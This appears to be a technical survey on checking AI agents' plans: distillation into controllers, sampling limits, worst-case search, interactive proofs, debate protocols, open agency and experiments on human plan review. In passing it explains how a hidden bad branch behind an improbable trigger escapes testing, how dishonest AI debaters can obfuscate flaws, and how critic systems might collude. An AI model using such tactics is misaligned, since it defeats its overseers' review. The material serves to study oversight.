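Suppose a network follows the five-state controller for the tiger problem, except that it opens the left door if 20 sounds pass without a lead of two. This happens about once in 860,000 rounds of listening. A recording of a million steps covers about 271,000 rounds, so the chance that it includes such a case is about 27%. If it doesn't, the copy made from the recording is the five-state controller. The model checker can then prove that the copy never opens a door without a lead of two, even though the network can open one.

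During Lexpop's training, the network may choose actions that are unavailable in the current state, and the simulator replaces them with random available ones. Lexpop deliberately leaves these actions out of the recording, which slightly changes performance.

Testing can establish a weaker, statistical link between the two. If the network and its copy make identical choices in all but a share $p$ of runs, their chances of success differ by at most $p$. If they never disagreed in 2,000 test runs, we could be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 0.15%. This limits how much their average performance can differ in the simulated world, but it doesn't tell us what the network does in the runs where they differ.

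Agarwal and colleagues propose a formal test of this kind. It uses only samples to check whether the distribution of strings a model produces is close to that of a weighted automaton, which is an automaton with a number on each transition. So far, their method for building such an automaton covers only transformers with one layer. It also requires a lot of computation, because it uses the network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to some length. With two symbols and a maximum length of ten, there are about 4.2 million combinations.

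The simplest solution is to let the agent run the controller and discard the network. The guarantee then covers the policy the agent follows, as far as the model is correct, but the controller may achieve less value than the network it was copied from.

### Copying a network into a tree or a program

Researchers call this kind of copying distillation. They often distill a network into a decision tree, which a program builds from a recording of the network's choices. Even a tree that agrees with the network in 99% of steps has a 63% chance of departing from it at least once in 100 steps, and after that it may be in situations that the recording doesn't cover.

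Kinská and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because none controls how much performance is lost. Their own trees have a guarantee on this loss, but they copy a policy from a model checker, not from a network. The loss can be large. The five-node maze trees of Brázdil and colleagues copied a table and more than doubled its average cost.

A designer can first turn the network into a controller, as Lexpop does, and then use Azeem and colleagues' method to turn the controller into trees. The second step doesn't change the policy, so any loss occurs in the first step, where it can be measured.

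Programs can be easier to read than trees, because they can count. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, learn C-RASP programs from examples by making random changes and mostly keeping those that help. Their program for deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced has four rules:

1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
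3. Note a violation wherever there are more closing than opening brackets.
4. Accept if there has been no violation and the two counts are equal.

Both readers and software can check these rules directly. Jiang and colleagues translate the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has fast model checkers. Learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds per test problem. Verification is undecidable in general, so this speed is evidence only about small programs. The method also learns its programs from example strings, and Jiang and colleagues say there is no practical way to translate an ordinary trained transformer into a C-RASP program.

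### Does legibility cost performance?

Short policies often do nearly as well as large ones when someone looks for them, which is the best argument that plans can be made readable with little effort. On all seven single-model problems, policies with three memory states came within 5% of a network with 15,000 parameters. Many of Kinská and colleagues' benchmarks needed only a single action once they allowed a small loss. A network's size is chosen before training and does not show how much memory the task needs, so a large network can contain a simple policy.

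The opposing view is that the most capable policies have no short legible form. The theorems on succinct policies support this view for some problems. They also apply to networks, so if Golowich and colleagues' assumption holds, some problems have no near-optimal policy that fits in a network of polynomial size, legible or not. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that even when a small transformer exists, an equivalent controller may be too large to build. Their result covers only exact equivalents, though, and a much smaller controller might still earn almost as much reward.

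The experiments are inconclusive because the problems on which copying lost little value seem to need little memory. Avoid-large is the exception, and there the loss grew as the network became more capable. This suggests that results from small problems will overstate how well copying works on tasks in which an agent has to remember a lot. On Avoid-large, Hudák and colleagues trained the copy with and without the memory limit, and the difference in value is the value lost by using the short form. The same test works on other problems.

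## Checking a plan without reading all of it

Many of the plans described so far are far too long for anyone to read, but a reviewer usually has a particular question, such as how often the plan fails or whether it ever takes a forbidden action. The reviewer can sometimes answer that question with a computer, a sample of runs or a dispute between two experts, after reading almost none of the plan.

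### The cost of evaluation

A computer evaluates a policy tree from the bottom row up. For each node and each hidden state, it computes the average reward from that point on, using the values it has already found for the row below. The seven-node tree for the tiger problem needs 14 values. A tree with ten observations and ten steps needs about 2.2 billion if the world has two states. A computer can calculate these in minutes, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. A person reading one node per second without a break would need 35 years to read the same tree.

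Evaluation can also tell a reviewer more than reading does when the plan is short. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one, and a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. For the plan "dig, dig, build", the moat exists with probability 3/4 when building starts, so the plan succeeds with probability

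$$\tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 0.4375.$$

The plan "dig, build, build" is just as easy to read, but it succeeds with probability 0.5625. Few readers would guess how much the two plans differ in their probability of success.

If a table lists the states, a computer can evaluate any such plan in polynomial time, with or without loops, using the method that computes the exact value of a finite-state controller. If yes-or-no features describe the world instead, the short policies in Liberatore's result are hard to evaluate, and Littman and colleagues prove that even a one-step plan can be. Evaluating plans without loops is complete for PP, the class of questions about whether more than half of a huge number of cases pass a quick check. In their proof, the only action flips a coin for each variable of a logical formula and reaches the goal if the formula comes out true.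 Taking this action once therefore succeeds more than half the time exactly when most settings of the variables satisfy the formula. Evaluating plans with loops is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has only one possible result. One action can carry out a single step of a long computation, and the plan repeats it until the computation ends. The checker then has to find out how the computation ends to know whether the plan reaches the goal.

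Compressing the plan has a similar effect, even in a tiny world. Suppose an agent sees 100 coin flips and then bets on red or black, and only red pays. A table for this world needs only a few hundred states. The plan is "bet on red if the flips satisfy this formula", followed by a page of clauses. Its average reward is the share of possible series of flips that satisfy the formula, so evaluating the plan means counting them. Written as a policy tree, the same plan has $2^{100}$ endings, but a computer would only have to add up their rewards, because whoever wrote the tree would already have worked out the bet for each series of flips. With the formula, the checker has to work out those bets.

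### Sampling

A reviewer can avoid the counting by running the plan many times in a simulator. This is usually quick even when the world is described by features, because a program can draw the next state one feature at a time. The runs only estimate the plan's success rate, but about 10,000 are enough to tell a rate of 50% from one of 51%. The hardness results concern much smaller differences. No feasible number of runs could detect a difference of one in $2^{100}$, for example, but few reviewers would care about it.

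If a plan fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that $N$ independent runs show no failure is $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.001$ and $N = 3{,}000$, this is about 5%. If 3,000 randomly drawn runs show no failure, the reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% limit is about $3/N$, so showing that a plan fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. The calculation doesn't depend on the plan's size and applies equally to a neural network and a tree with a billion nodes.

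However, a sample of runs can easily miss a single bad branch. Suppose a plan works on every branch except one, which the agent reaches only if 40 yes-or-no observations come in a particular order. If all orders are equally likely in the simulator, the agent reaches that branch about once in 1.1 trillion runs, and 3,000 runs have about a three-in-a-billion chance of finding it. The plan's average performance is excellent, and would remain so if the real observations were equally random. But someone who knows the order could produce it on purpose, for example by showing a robot a series of signs. Anyone who wanted to hide a bad branch would choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to produce.

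*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the same limit for tests of AI systems. If a system answers 60% of a standardized set of questions correctly, it will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real-world tasks don't come from the set.

### Searching for the worst case

A checker can look for the run that does the most damage instead of drawing runs at random. People who compute poker strategies score them this way, by fixing the strategy, computing the opponent's best reply and reporting how much that opponent wins per hand. This is a stricter test than sampling. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who chooses rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time will break even on average against an opponent who plays at random, however many rounds they play. But an opponent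 who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, an average gain of 0.25 per round.

A computer can find the worst branch of a policy tree in one pass. In a finite-state controller, it can follow the links from the starting pair of world state and memory state and list every pair the agent can reach. Either search would find the branch behind the 40 observations, because it checks every branch, however unlikely. If the plan is a short program, the search can take exponential time. If it finds a bad branch, the result is a single history, which anyone can check by running the program on it. If it finds none, there is usually no comparably short evidence that none exists.

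Even a plan that leaves open only the order of its steps can be hard to check in this way. One of Littman and colleagues' sand-castle plans contains three digs and two attempts to build, and requires at least two digs before each attempt. Two orders satisfy this, with success probabilities of 0.656 and 0.672, so the plan's worst case is 0.656. With more steps there can be exponentially many orders, and deciding whether all of them do well enough is co-NP-complete, even if a table lists the states. (A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is one bad order.)

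The reviewer also has to decide what the imagined opponent controls. In the tiger problem, either sound can be wrong, so in the worst case the agent meets the tiger under every plan that opens a door. It would be more useful to search for a history after which the agent opens a door without having heard two more sounds from one side than from the other.

### Questioning a prover who may lie

A checker with little computing power can get help from someone with much more, without having to trust them. The games between a verifier and a prover in Allender and colleagues' proof work this way. They are interactive proofs, and IP is the class of problems that such proofs can settle in polynomial time. Adi Shamir proved that IP equals PSPACE, a theorem Lusena and colleagues used to construct their hard POMDPs. It means that a verifier can check claims about exponentially large trees.

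The basic technique works on a small example. A plan has three yes-or-no observations and therefore eight branches. It succeeds if the third observation is "yes" or the first two both are, which is true of five branches. Suppose the prover claims that six succeed. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the verifier writes the condition for success as

$$f(x,y,z) = xy + z - xyz,$$

which is 1 on a successful branch and 0 on any other. But the formula also has a value when $x$ is 7, and the verifier uses this to catch the lie. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 101.

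The verifier first asks for the sum of $f$ over the four combinations of $y$ and $z$, as a formula in $x$. The true answer is $2+x$, which gives 2 for $x=0$ and 3 for $x=1$, five in total. To defend a total of six, the prover has to send a different formula, such as $2+2x$. The verifier now picks a random number, say $x = 7$. At that point the prover's formula gives 16 and the true one gives 9, so the prover has to defend a new false claim. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible numbers would have made the lie come true. The same thing happens with $y$ and $z$:

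| Round | True formula | Prover's formula | Random number | True value | Value the prover has to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2+x$ | $2+2x$ | $x=7$ | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | $1+7y$ | $1+14y$ | $y=4$ | 29 | 57 |
| 3 | $28-27z$ | $28+z$ | $z=10$ | 61 | 38 |

At the end, the verifier puts 7, 4 and 10 into $f$, gets 61 instead of 38, and rejects the claim. The prover had at most about a 3% chance of escaping, and a larger number in place of 101 makes this chance negligible. With 100 observations, the conversation takes 100 rounds, although the plan has $2^{100}$ branches. Because the count is exact, the verifier can also check the claim that no branch at all fails, which is beyond the reach of sampling. (The full theorem needs a further trick for claims about the best possible plan.)

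An honest prover must compute the sums, which may take exponential time. The verifier needs a formula for success. The method fails when the criterion is human judgement, because no person could judge a branch on which the first observation was "7".

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the arithmetic with a second prover. Two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and that agent wins while the other loses.

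Suppose Alice claims that six of the eight branches succeed, three after a first "no" and three after a first "yes". Bob disputes the number for "no". Alice splits it into one success if the second observation is "no" and two if it is "yes". Bob disputes the two and points to the branch "no, yes, no". The judge reads that branch, sees that the plan fails there, and rules for Bob. The judge has read one branch of eight, and would still read only one if there were $2^{100}$ branches, after 100 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They prove that with perfect play and a polynomial-time judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. The result also holds if the judge consults a person whose reasoning nobody can write as a formula.

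Alice proposes a plan, and Bob reads it for the branch with the worst consequences. The reviewer then judges only what the two disagree about, without having to read the whole plan. Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with programs as debaters and judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the judge picked the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. The result shows that the choice of evidence can favour honesty, but the experiment involved no plans, human judges or arguments in words.

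The proposal rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues list cases in which this may fail, such as when judges believe what they already wanted to believe. Another of their worries applies directly to POMDPs, because the halving method cannot check whether a run of a random process is typical. In the tiger problem, Alice could present a run in which 20 sounds in a row are wrong. Each wrong sound is plausible, since it happens 15% of the time, so Bob can't point to any single step as the lie, even though the chance of all 20 is about three in $10^{17}$.

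Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report a more general difficulty from experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. Their example is a very large number that is known to be composite but that nobody can factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some $X$ and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which without making progress on the factoring. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is not too large or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong. The hidden branch behind 40 observations is such a flaw, because Bob may suspect that it exists and still be unable to find it.

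Later protocols deal with parts of this problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest side can win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the full argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, Alice breaks her claim into parts and Bob gives each part a probability. Alice then has to pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw that neither can find, Bob can win by giving low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, which they corrected in July 2026, covers Bob's side even when his computing power is only comparable to Alice's.

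A correct argument can lose under this protocol, though. Alice can count on winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that every branch of a plan is safe is unlikely to be stable. If Bob gives each of 100 branches a 99% chance of being safe and treats them as independent, the probability that all of them are safe is only 37%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also lists as open problems that Bob can no longer offer counterarguments and that Alice has to estimate probabilities accurately.

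Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, at least one of them truthful. They use a single untrusted prover instead, and let the verifier ask a human expert or a database a few questions. Their main protocols require the result to be robust, meaning it stays the same if a small share of the expert's answers change. If a result stays the same with up to 1% of the answers wrong, a false result requires more than 1% to be wrong, and 300 random checks would catch at least one wrong answer with probability 95%.

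*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by using the fact that the prover is a program. The verifier saves the program's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking another, so the program cannot adjust one answer to match another. In one experiment, the full computation consulted an image classifier up to 67 million times, while the verifier consulted it about 76 times. The guarantee fails if the program can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. The protocol uses no cryptography, partly because Guan and colleagues expect AI to cast doubt on unproven assumptions. They cite claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that were discovered by AI and are still under review. If these hold up, Golowich and colleagues' lower bounds on planning time, which assume the hypothesis,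 will no longer be justified.

Requiring robustness is reasonable when the question is how well a plan does on average, but it rules out asking whether any branch ends in disaster, because one changed answer can reverse the verdict. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind works for every computation, since a verifier would have to check every answer the result depends on.

The same gap appears in safety arguments based on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires a developer to show that training has brought both sides close to their best play, that the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, that this share won't grow during use, and that mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. The last claim is the hardest to defend for a plan in which a single mistake could be a disaster.

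### The model and the criterion

Littman and colleagues' definition of plan evaluation takes the model, the goal and the required probability of success as inputs, so the computation cannot check whether they are correct. The five-state controller's value of 19.4 is therefore wrong if the agent hears less accurately than the tiger model assumes, and simulated runs and interactive proofs based on that model have the same error. If a delivery robot's model contains no people, no branch of its plan describes meeting a person, so even a complete search of the plan will not find such a meeting. A debater could point out the omission, but only if the rules allow arguments about the model as well as the plan.

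The reviewer must also write down what counts as acceptable. The rule "an average value of at least 19" accepts a controller that meets the tiger about eight times in 1,000 steps. The rule "never meet the tiger" excludes every plan that ever opens a door, and "never open a door without a lead of two" accepts the five-state controller again. Checking by computer or interactive proof requires an exact rule. Debate can work with instructions in ordinary language, but if two judges following the same instructions would disagree about a branch, a debate that ends at that branch does not settle whether the plan is acceptable.

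## How much of a plan people can read and judge

Some proposals for supervising AI systems leave the final decision on a plan to a person. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, makes such a proposal for large tasks like building a factory or developing a drug. The alternative he wants to avoid is a single agent that plans internally, where nobody else can read the plan, and then acts on it. In an open agency, different systems do different parts of the job:

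1. People state a goal and its limits, such as a budget, and several AI models propose plans for reaching it.
2. Other AI models criticize and compare the plans.
3. People choose a plan with the help of these assessments.
4. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps, while further systems monitor the results.

*Role Architectures*, a later post about the same model, describes choosing among the options as a human role, which AI systems support by evaluating and explaining them.

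Drexler says people may be able to interpret the planner's plans, "with caveats", because the planner has to write them in a form that other systems can follow. He suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. He also expects other benefits. The planner receives its goal as a prompt, so it has no goal of its own to defend when people change their minds. Each task has a budget and a deadline, which limit what an agent can do to gain power. Drexler also argues that imperfect methods of aligning AI systems with human intentions would work better in this arrangement, and that failures would be less catastrophic.

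Approval also works on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* discusses an agent that makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The company that deployed the agent could have required explicit approval before the agent acted, and the airline could have required a person's consent to the purchase. Some coding agents have a mode in which they write a plan and wait for the user's approval before changing any files.

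Readers of Drexler's post *The Open Agency Model* objected that an organization with people in its decisions might be too slow to stop a hostile AI system and too expensive for many ordinary uses. A commenter who defended the model replied that AI systems could do the evaluation automatically. If nanotechnology were used to reverse ageing, for example, he expected terabytes of machine instructions that people could not check, so other AI systems would have to. This would answer the objection about speed, but people would no longer review the details. Another commenter wrote that someone should first use safety engineering methods to work out how likely human gatekeeping is to help. He added that developers could put the same gatekeeping around a single agent.

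### Reading time

At one node per second, a complete plan with two observations and 20 steps, which has 1,048,575 nodes, takes about 36 eight-hour days to read. For the plan with ten observations and ten steps, the 35 years without a break become 175 years at 220 eight-hour days a year. The table shows the longest complete plan that one person can read in a given time:

| Reading time | Nodes read | Longest plan, two observations | Longest plan, ten observations |
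|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 | 11 steps | 4 steps |
| One eight-hour day | 28,800 | 14 steps | 5 steps |
| One working year | 6,336,000 | 22 steps | 7 steps |
| A career of 40 years | 253,440,000 | 27 steps | 9 steps |

Each further step doubles the size of a two-observation plan, so the assumed reviewing speed makes little difference to the longest plan a person can review in a day. If a reviewer needs a minute for each node instead of a second, the limit falls from 14 steps to 8.

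Following a single branch takes far less time, since a branch of a 20-step plan has only 20 nodes. A reviewer can find out in under a minute what the agent will do after one particular series of observations. Reviewing the plan is difficult because there are so many possible series to check.

### Experiments with rules and trees

People scan simple rules at roughly one node per second. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, a subject nobody had prior knowledge of. A rule might recommend vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a given recommendation, or decide whether the answer would change if one fact were different.

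In experiments by Lage and colleagues, each extra line in a rule set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, added about six seconds. The size of the rule set had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed people down instead of causing more mistakes. They also dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 128 of the 300 people recruited for the two experiments on size.

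The type of question mattered more in those experiments. Questions about a changed fact took people 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer than questions that asked them to work out a recommendation, and the odds of a correct answer were four to five times lower. A person reviewing a contingent plan has to ask this kind of question at every branch point, to check what happens if the agent observes something else.

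In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), 69 people answered 98 questions about decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each node and the depth of the tree. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to go to answer the question. This fits the reading arithmetic, by which a person can manage one deep question about a large tree but not a complete review.

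The format matters as well. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared the three formats using participants who, according to Piltaver and colleagues, were business students with no experience of any of them. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with tables in which exactly one row applies to each case.

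Evidence on size alone is mixed. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which people found it harder to predict a model's output from a longer explanation. They also cite Allahyari and Lavesson as showing that larger models are sometimes easier to interpret, but Piltaver and colleagues cite the same work as showing that more complex models tend to be harder to understand. All the rule sets and trees for which Lage and Piltaver give sizes would fit on one page, so these experiments don't show how well people would judge a plan with thousands of nodes.

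### Approving specifications and plans

Short documents can also be hard to judge. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "between steps 5 and 10, stay at least two squares away from every red robot". They showed 62 people a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team's robots. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey the rules.

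On average, participants got 45% of the answers right. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but approving everything would have given about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid. Participants tended to approve. They usually recognized valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all plans.

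People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Neither the format of the rules (formulas, indented English text or a decision tree) nor their length, from 17 to 49 symbols, made a significant difference. The researchers did see a slight trend towards more errors with longer rules. All the participants were new to the game, and people who check such rules for a living might do better. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

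In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. For each task, the assistant wrote a list of steps without branches and then carried it out. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the assistant's six plans were flawed.

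The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result. Between 75% and 97% of each group judged the plan correctly on the three tasks where it was correct, but only 3% to 27% did on the tasks where it was flawed. The average over all six tasks was about 50%, the same score a person would get by trusting every original plan. One participant said they left most plans alone because "they looked fine".

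Editing helped with one flaw, in a plan that put two currency transactions into one step although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Nobody got a correct result without editing, compared with 10% to 13% of people with it. On the three tasks where the original plan was perfect, editing lowered the average plan quality from 5 points to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Of 717 tasks with a plan of the highest quality, 235 still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the assistant filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. For a trip to Japan, the plan was right, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. The success rate rose from at most 6% to about 22% when participants approved each action.

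These participants were volunteers on a website who received a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result. An operator whose own money or safety is at stake may check plans more carefully. But the plans had no branches, and a complete contingent plan would require the same judgement on every branch.

### Review under load

The experiments gave people a fixed number of cases, but in an organization the amount of material to review can grow faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI tools. The study measures work in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can examine before they are merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January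 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months. By then, the volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
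| A review by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So careful review did not increase with demand, and most of the extra work went into approvals that left no record of what the reviewer had looked at.

The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly. According to He, Agarwal and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that the reversal rate misses many defects and does not measure how easy the code is to maintain. The study covers one company that was keen on AI, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools. It also concerns finished code, which engineers can test and reverse, whereas a person who approves a plan for a physical robot may not be able to undo the result.

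### Emergency procedures at nuclear power plants

Nuclear power plant operators have long worked with written contingent plans. Before 1979, these plans were organized by event. Operators first had to identify the accident, such as a broken steam line or a loss of cooling water, and then follow the procedure for it.

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened after a fault in another system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The water level in one tank was rising, and the operators had been trained not to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling. For more than two hours they didn't recognize that the reactor was losing water, and part of the core melted.

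A procedure for losing cooling water was of no use to people who didn't know it was happening. The accident also combined a fault, a stuck valve, a misleading light and a human error, and no list can cover all such combinations. If 100 components can fail, there are 100 single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, not counting the mistakes operators might make.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to revise their procedures, and operators moved to procedures based on symptoms. These start from a short list of conditions that must hold in any accident, for example that the nuclear chain reaction has stopped, that water covers and cools the core, and that the heat has somewhere to go. Operators check the instruments for each condition and restore any that is failing, whether or not they know the cause. Some plants also kept procedures for particular events,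 to use once operators had identified what went wrong.

Such a procedure merges branches, so that thousands of different accidents lead to the same few checks and responses. The document can then be short enough to read, test on a simulator and practise. This is possible because very different accidents threaten the same few functions, which isn't true of every planning problem. The procedures also depend on the instruments, and an indicator light can still be misleading. Severe accidents are so rare that counting them can't show how much the change has helped.

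### The argument that nobody can review a fully branching plan

A plan is reviewable if a person can judge in a stated time, with stated tools, whether it is acceptable. The argument against reviewing complete contingent plans runs as follows:

1. The number of nodes in a complete contingent plan grows exponentially with the horizon.
2. To judge the plan, a person has to read all of it.
3. A person can read only a limited number of nodes in the time available.
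4. Beyond a modest horizon, therefore, nobody can review a complete contingent plan.

The conclusion is about long plans; anyone can review the seven-node plan for the tiger problem. The limit on how much people can read is hard to dispute. The experiments suggest that people judge even short plans poorly, so the limit on how much they can review may be much lower than the one in the reading table.

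Whether a person has to read the whole plan depends on what counts as acceptable. Sampling branches is enough to judge average performance, but if a single disastrous branch makes the plan unacceptable, someone or something has to check every branch or, as in a debate, find the bad one.

Hierarchy can offset the exponential growth when parts of a plan repeat. People manage long procedures by dividing them into named parts, such as "check the mailbox". Suppose a planner divides the plan with two observations and 20 steps into subplans of five steps. Each subplan has 31 nodes and 32 possible endings, counting the observation after its last action. If no subplan repeats, the plan contains 1 + 32 + 1,024 + 32,768 = 33,825 subplans, with 33,825 × 31 = 1,048,575 nodes in total, the same number as before. If the plan uses only ten different subplans, the reviewer reads their 310 nodes and the 320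 links that determine which subplan follows each ending. At one entry per second, this takes ten and a half minutes instead of 36 eight-hour days.

All of the saving comes from reusing subplans, and the result is a finite-state controller with subplans in place of single actions. The theorems on succinct policies imply that, under their assumptions, some problems have no good policy with enough reuse. Naming the parts can also slow readers. Lage and colleagues found that people answered 8 to 13 seconds more slowly when the rules defined concepts separately and referred to them by name than when each rule spelled them out. Each concept appeared only twice, so names may help when a plan uses the same part hundreds of times.

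A summary of any plan can be short because its writer can leave things out. A reviewer learns little about rare cases from a list of common ones, as with the pruned trees that lost a branch for collisions. A statement about every branch, such as "the robot never enters the kitchen", covers the rare cases too, but the reviewer needs some assurance that it is true of the plan and also has to see what it fails to rule out. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment had to judge such statements about all plans, and they did worse than someone who approved everything would have.

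Dividing a plan among reviewers lets them read more than one person could. A hundred people could read the plan with 1,048,575 nodes in about three hours. The plan with ten observations and ten steps would take 1,000 people 39 working days, and adding an eleventh step would require 10,000 people to finish in the same time. The plan grows exponentially with the number of steps, but reading capacity grows only in proportion to the number of reviewers. A thousand times as many reviewers could therefore handle a plan with only ten more steps if there are two observations, or three more if there are ten.

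Each reviewer also sees only part of the plan. Suppose that 1,000 branches each have a one in 10,000 chance of occurring and each ends in the loss of the robot. A reviewer who sees one of them may reasonably accept that small risk, but together they destroy the robot in 10% of runs. The one person who reads a bad branch may also miss its flaw. If each reader notices a flaw 20% of the time, which is within the range for the flawed plans in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, it takes 14 independent readers to find it with 95% probability. Fourteen readers would not be enough if the plan misled all of them in the same way.

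If the reviewer can state an exact rule, a computer can often check every branch of the plan against it, so the reviewer has to judge only the rule and the model of the world. These are much shorter than the plan, but Siu and colleagues' results suggest that they also need careful review. They propose letting people choose among several specifications instead of approving one, showing example runs next to the rules, and training people to look for violations as auditors do.

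If nobody can write an exact rule, AI systems can act as critics and report what they find, as in Drexler's model and at the software company. Several critics help more when they make different mistakes. Two critics that each miss 10% of flawed plans will both miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. This is one reason Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics, though the commenter who wanted a safety analysis pointed out that the model doesn't rule out collusion between the systems. Developers can measure part of the overlap by planting known flaws in plans and counting how many both critics miss.
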